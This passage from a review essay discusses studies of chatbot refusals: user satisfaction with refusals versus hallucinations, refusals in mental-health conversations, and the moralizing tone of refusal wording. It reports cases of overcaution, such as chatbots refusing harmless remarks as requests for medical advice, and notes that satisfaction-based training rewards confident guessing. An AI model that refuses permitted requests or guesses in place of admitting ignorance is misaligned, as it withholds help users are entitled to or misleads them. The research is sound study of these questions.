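| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four refusals with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

### Wrong answers and refusals

In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals. They could partly tell correct answers from hallucinations. On a 5-point accuracy scale, they rated correct answers about 3.9 and hallucinations about 3.1.

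Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is incorrect. The ratings show this preference, but the 3.1 for hallucinations is close to the middle of the scale, so participants seem to have been unsure about them. The experiment doesn't show that people want answers they know to be false. Participants also had nothing at stake, and a person who had acted on the bad advice about lawyers would probably rate it lower. Asked afterwards whether they would rather get some answer than none, participants gave an average response of 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral.

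The ratings matter for training whether or not users are reasonable. If developers train a model on people's satisfaction with single replies, the training will reward a plausible guess more than an admission that the model doesn't know.

### What a refusal costs

Two refusals with reasons lowered average satisfaction from 3.38 to 3.21, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The refusals might have made people less satisfied with the other replies, or the average might have fallen only because the refusals themselves scored badly.

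Almost all of the loss comes from the refusals' own low scores. The group's 18 replies averaged 3.214 before rounding, for a total of about 57.85 points. The two refusals averaged 1.908 and contributed about 3.82 of those points. That leaves 54.03 points for the other 16 replies, an average of 3.38, which is the same as in the group that saw no refusals.

How much a refusal lowers satisfaction also depends on what it replaces. When refusals were rare, a refusal with a reason scored 1.1 points below a hallucination and 1.9 points below a correct answer. In the experiment, refusals replaced equal numbers of both. A model that could predict its errors perfectly, and refused only in those cases, would lower satisfaction less. With two such refusals and the same ratings, its average would be about 3.26, still slightly below the 3.38 for a model that guessed.

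### When giving a reason stops helping

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. The difference between these two effects was significant, which is better evidence that frequency matters than finding a significant rise in only one condition. Zheng and colleagues had found that explanations help, and this result suggests that they help less when refusals are frequent.

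Nahar and colleagues infer that giving a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for refusing too often. This is plausible, but repetition may also have made the reasons sound like stock phrases. People who saw two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while people who saw four read each reason twice, in almost the same words. A chatbot that said exactly what information it was missing might do better, even if it refused often.

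Refusals without a reason scored the same whether there were two or four of them. A score of 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1 could hardly be lower, so this result doesn't show that people tolerate frequent unexplained refusals.

### Opinions of the chatbot as a whole

After the last question, participants rated the chatbot on 13 items, including how likable, competent and trustworthy it was. Their ratings did not differ significantly across the five groups. People can evidently be annoyed by a few refusals without thinking much worse of the system. However, each participant saw only one version of the chatbot, and every version answered many of the questions incorrectly. Those errors may have mattered more than the refusals.

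Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting ignorance makes a chatbot seem more reliable when it does answer. Correct answers scored between 3.86 and 3.92 for accuracy in the groups that saw refusals and 3.98 in the group that didn't, and none of the differences was significant. But half of the answers were false in every group, so the chatbot that refused was no more reliable than the one that always answered, and participants had no reason to think it was. The experiment did not include a chatbot whose refusals kept it from making mistakes, which people might well come to trust.

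### People who want definite answers

Some people want definite answers more than others do, a trait psychologists call "need for cognitive closure". Nahar and colleagues measured it by asking participants how well six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain", described them. They expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with refusals.

The ratings of individual replies did not support this, since answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals whether people's need for closure was low, average or high. But when rating the chatbot as a whole, people whose need was one standard deviation above average scored the version that never refused 0.41 points higher than the versions that refused. People with an average or low need showed no significant preference.

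People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinated ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. So the people who most like a chatbot that always answers are also somewhat easier to mislead. Nahar and colleagues reasonably advise against lowering the standard for answering to please these users, and suggest fuller explanations or clearer next steps instead.

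### Refusals in mental health conversations

People who talk to a chatbot about grief or suicidal thoughts have much more at stake than quiz participants, and some have confided in it for months. Tang and colleagues studied refusals in such conversations and presented their work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of these users and ten of the professionals.

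In the survey, people read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, long-term effects averaged 4.07 and short-term effects 3.49. These averages are all close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely, so the differences are only suggestive. The descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly report bad experiences, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves.

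The interviews are more informative. Tang and colleagues use them to divide a refusal into five stages: the user's prior expectations, the trigger, the wording, the referral to other help, and the aftermath.

**Expectations.** One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbots and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend. He was angry when it would not discuss something. Another man saw his chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help him in an online quarrel. Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people start to rely on them. One professional compared this to telling patients at the outset that she must act if she thinks they may kill themselves. Another wanted a list of signs that a chatbot is doing harm, like the side effects listed on a medicine label.

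Some users objected to what triggered a refusal. When a man over 65 remarked that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He had not asked for any, and he began to worry about what might happen to the information he had shared. The chatbot told a woman who was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer that it could not break curses. Both users wanted it to ask what they meant before refusing. Professionals also suggested matching the response to the level of risk. Clinicians assessing a suicidal patient, for example, ask about plans, means and earlier attempts, and judge the risk by the answers.

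A clarifying question seems a good idea when a remark is ambiguous. It protects less against people who mean harm, since they can lie, and it helps other users only if their answers can change what the chatbot does.

Users distinguished "hard" refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from "soft" ones that steer the conversation elsewhere. One woman felt shame the first time she got a hard refusal, but she came to prefer them because she could at least recognize them. She thought soft refusals seemed gentler to newcomers but over time made it hard to know when the chatbot was really responding to her. Her experience is a reason for caution about the high ratings for partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where people judged each reply once and had no chance to learn the pattern.

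Users preferred wording that put the blame on the system. The same woman liked a message from Replika, a companion app, saying that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. This wording is kind, but it is misleading if the real cause is a rule. A chatbot could avoid both blaming and misleading the user by mentioning the rule and adding that they have done nothing wrong. The woman also proposed a "listening mode", in which people could keep writing while the chatbot held back its usual replies. Professionals wanted refusals to acknowledge the person's feelings, because someone who already feels hopeless may conclude that even a machine doesn't want to help.

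Many refusals end by advising the user to seek professional help. The man over 65 felt "infantilized" by being told to see a doctor, which he could have thought of himself. The woman who preferred hard refusals has a disability and found advice to take a walk outside distressing. She was also wary of 988, the American crisis line, because a call can bring the police. Another user was angry at the referral but later decided that ChatGPT had been right, and he noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital.

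The professionals generally supported referrals because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis, although one said that receiving only a phone number can feel as if the AI is "hanging up". They recommended naming local services and offering a choice, such as a phone line or a text line. A California law, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. The law presumably still lets operators offer a choice, but Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard messages.

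After a refusal, some users calmed down and accepted that it was for their safety. One accepted it but still felt that nobody could help him. The woman who had asked about prayer switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave her some of the guidance she wanted. A refusal meant to direct someone to a doctor can therefore lead them to a competing chatbot, and satisfaction ratings would not show this.

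Professionals pointed out that a therapist who has to report a patient's suicidal plans can work to regain the patient's trust afterwards. They suggested that chatbots check in later, and one proposed asking users whom they had called, since people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. This might work, but it relies on users' attachment to the chatbot, which made the refusals hurt and worried other professionals in the study.

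Interviews with six users can show that a reaction occurs and why. The preference for blunt refusals, for example, would be hard to discover from ratings alone. But the interviews can't show how common any reaction is, particularly since people with memorable experiences were more likely to volunteer. The interviewers also showed participants six recommendations drawn from the survey, so some of the agreement with them may be due to the prompting. The study didn't test the recommendations on users, so it can't show that they would work.

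### Judgement in the wording

The way chatbots phrase refusals may partly explain the shame that one interviewee described. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that refusals tend to open apologetically and then moralize, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". In the OpenAI and Anthropic refusals that Li and colleagues collected, the moralizing continued after the apologies stopped.

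Li and colleagues also compared refusals across 14 kinds of harmful request. Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were the most empathetic and the least condemning, but about 40% of them still explicitly presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. This is concerning because clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgemental attitude towards people who harm themselves, who often feel ashamed already. However, the figure comes from a small number of prompts, taken from a safety test and a public collection of chatbot conversations.

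Expressions of empathy can also imply a judgement about the user. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested professional help for thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues think such replies treat the user as mentally ill. The suggestion seems sensible for a person with violent urges but would probably irritate a novelist.

Both analyses cover texts, not users' reactions. Those reactions differed a good deal even among the creative writers in Qin and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues call for user studies to test whether different styles of refusal affect users' shame, trust and attempts to argue with the chatbot.
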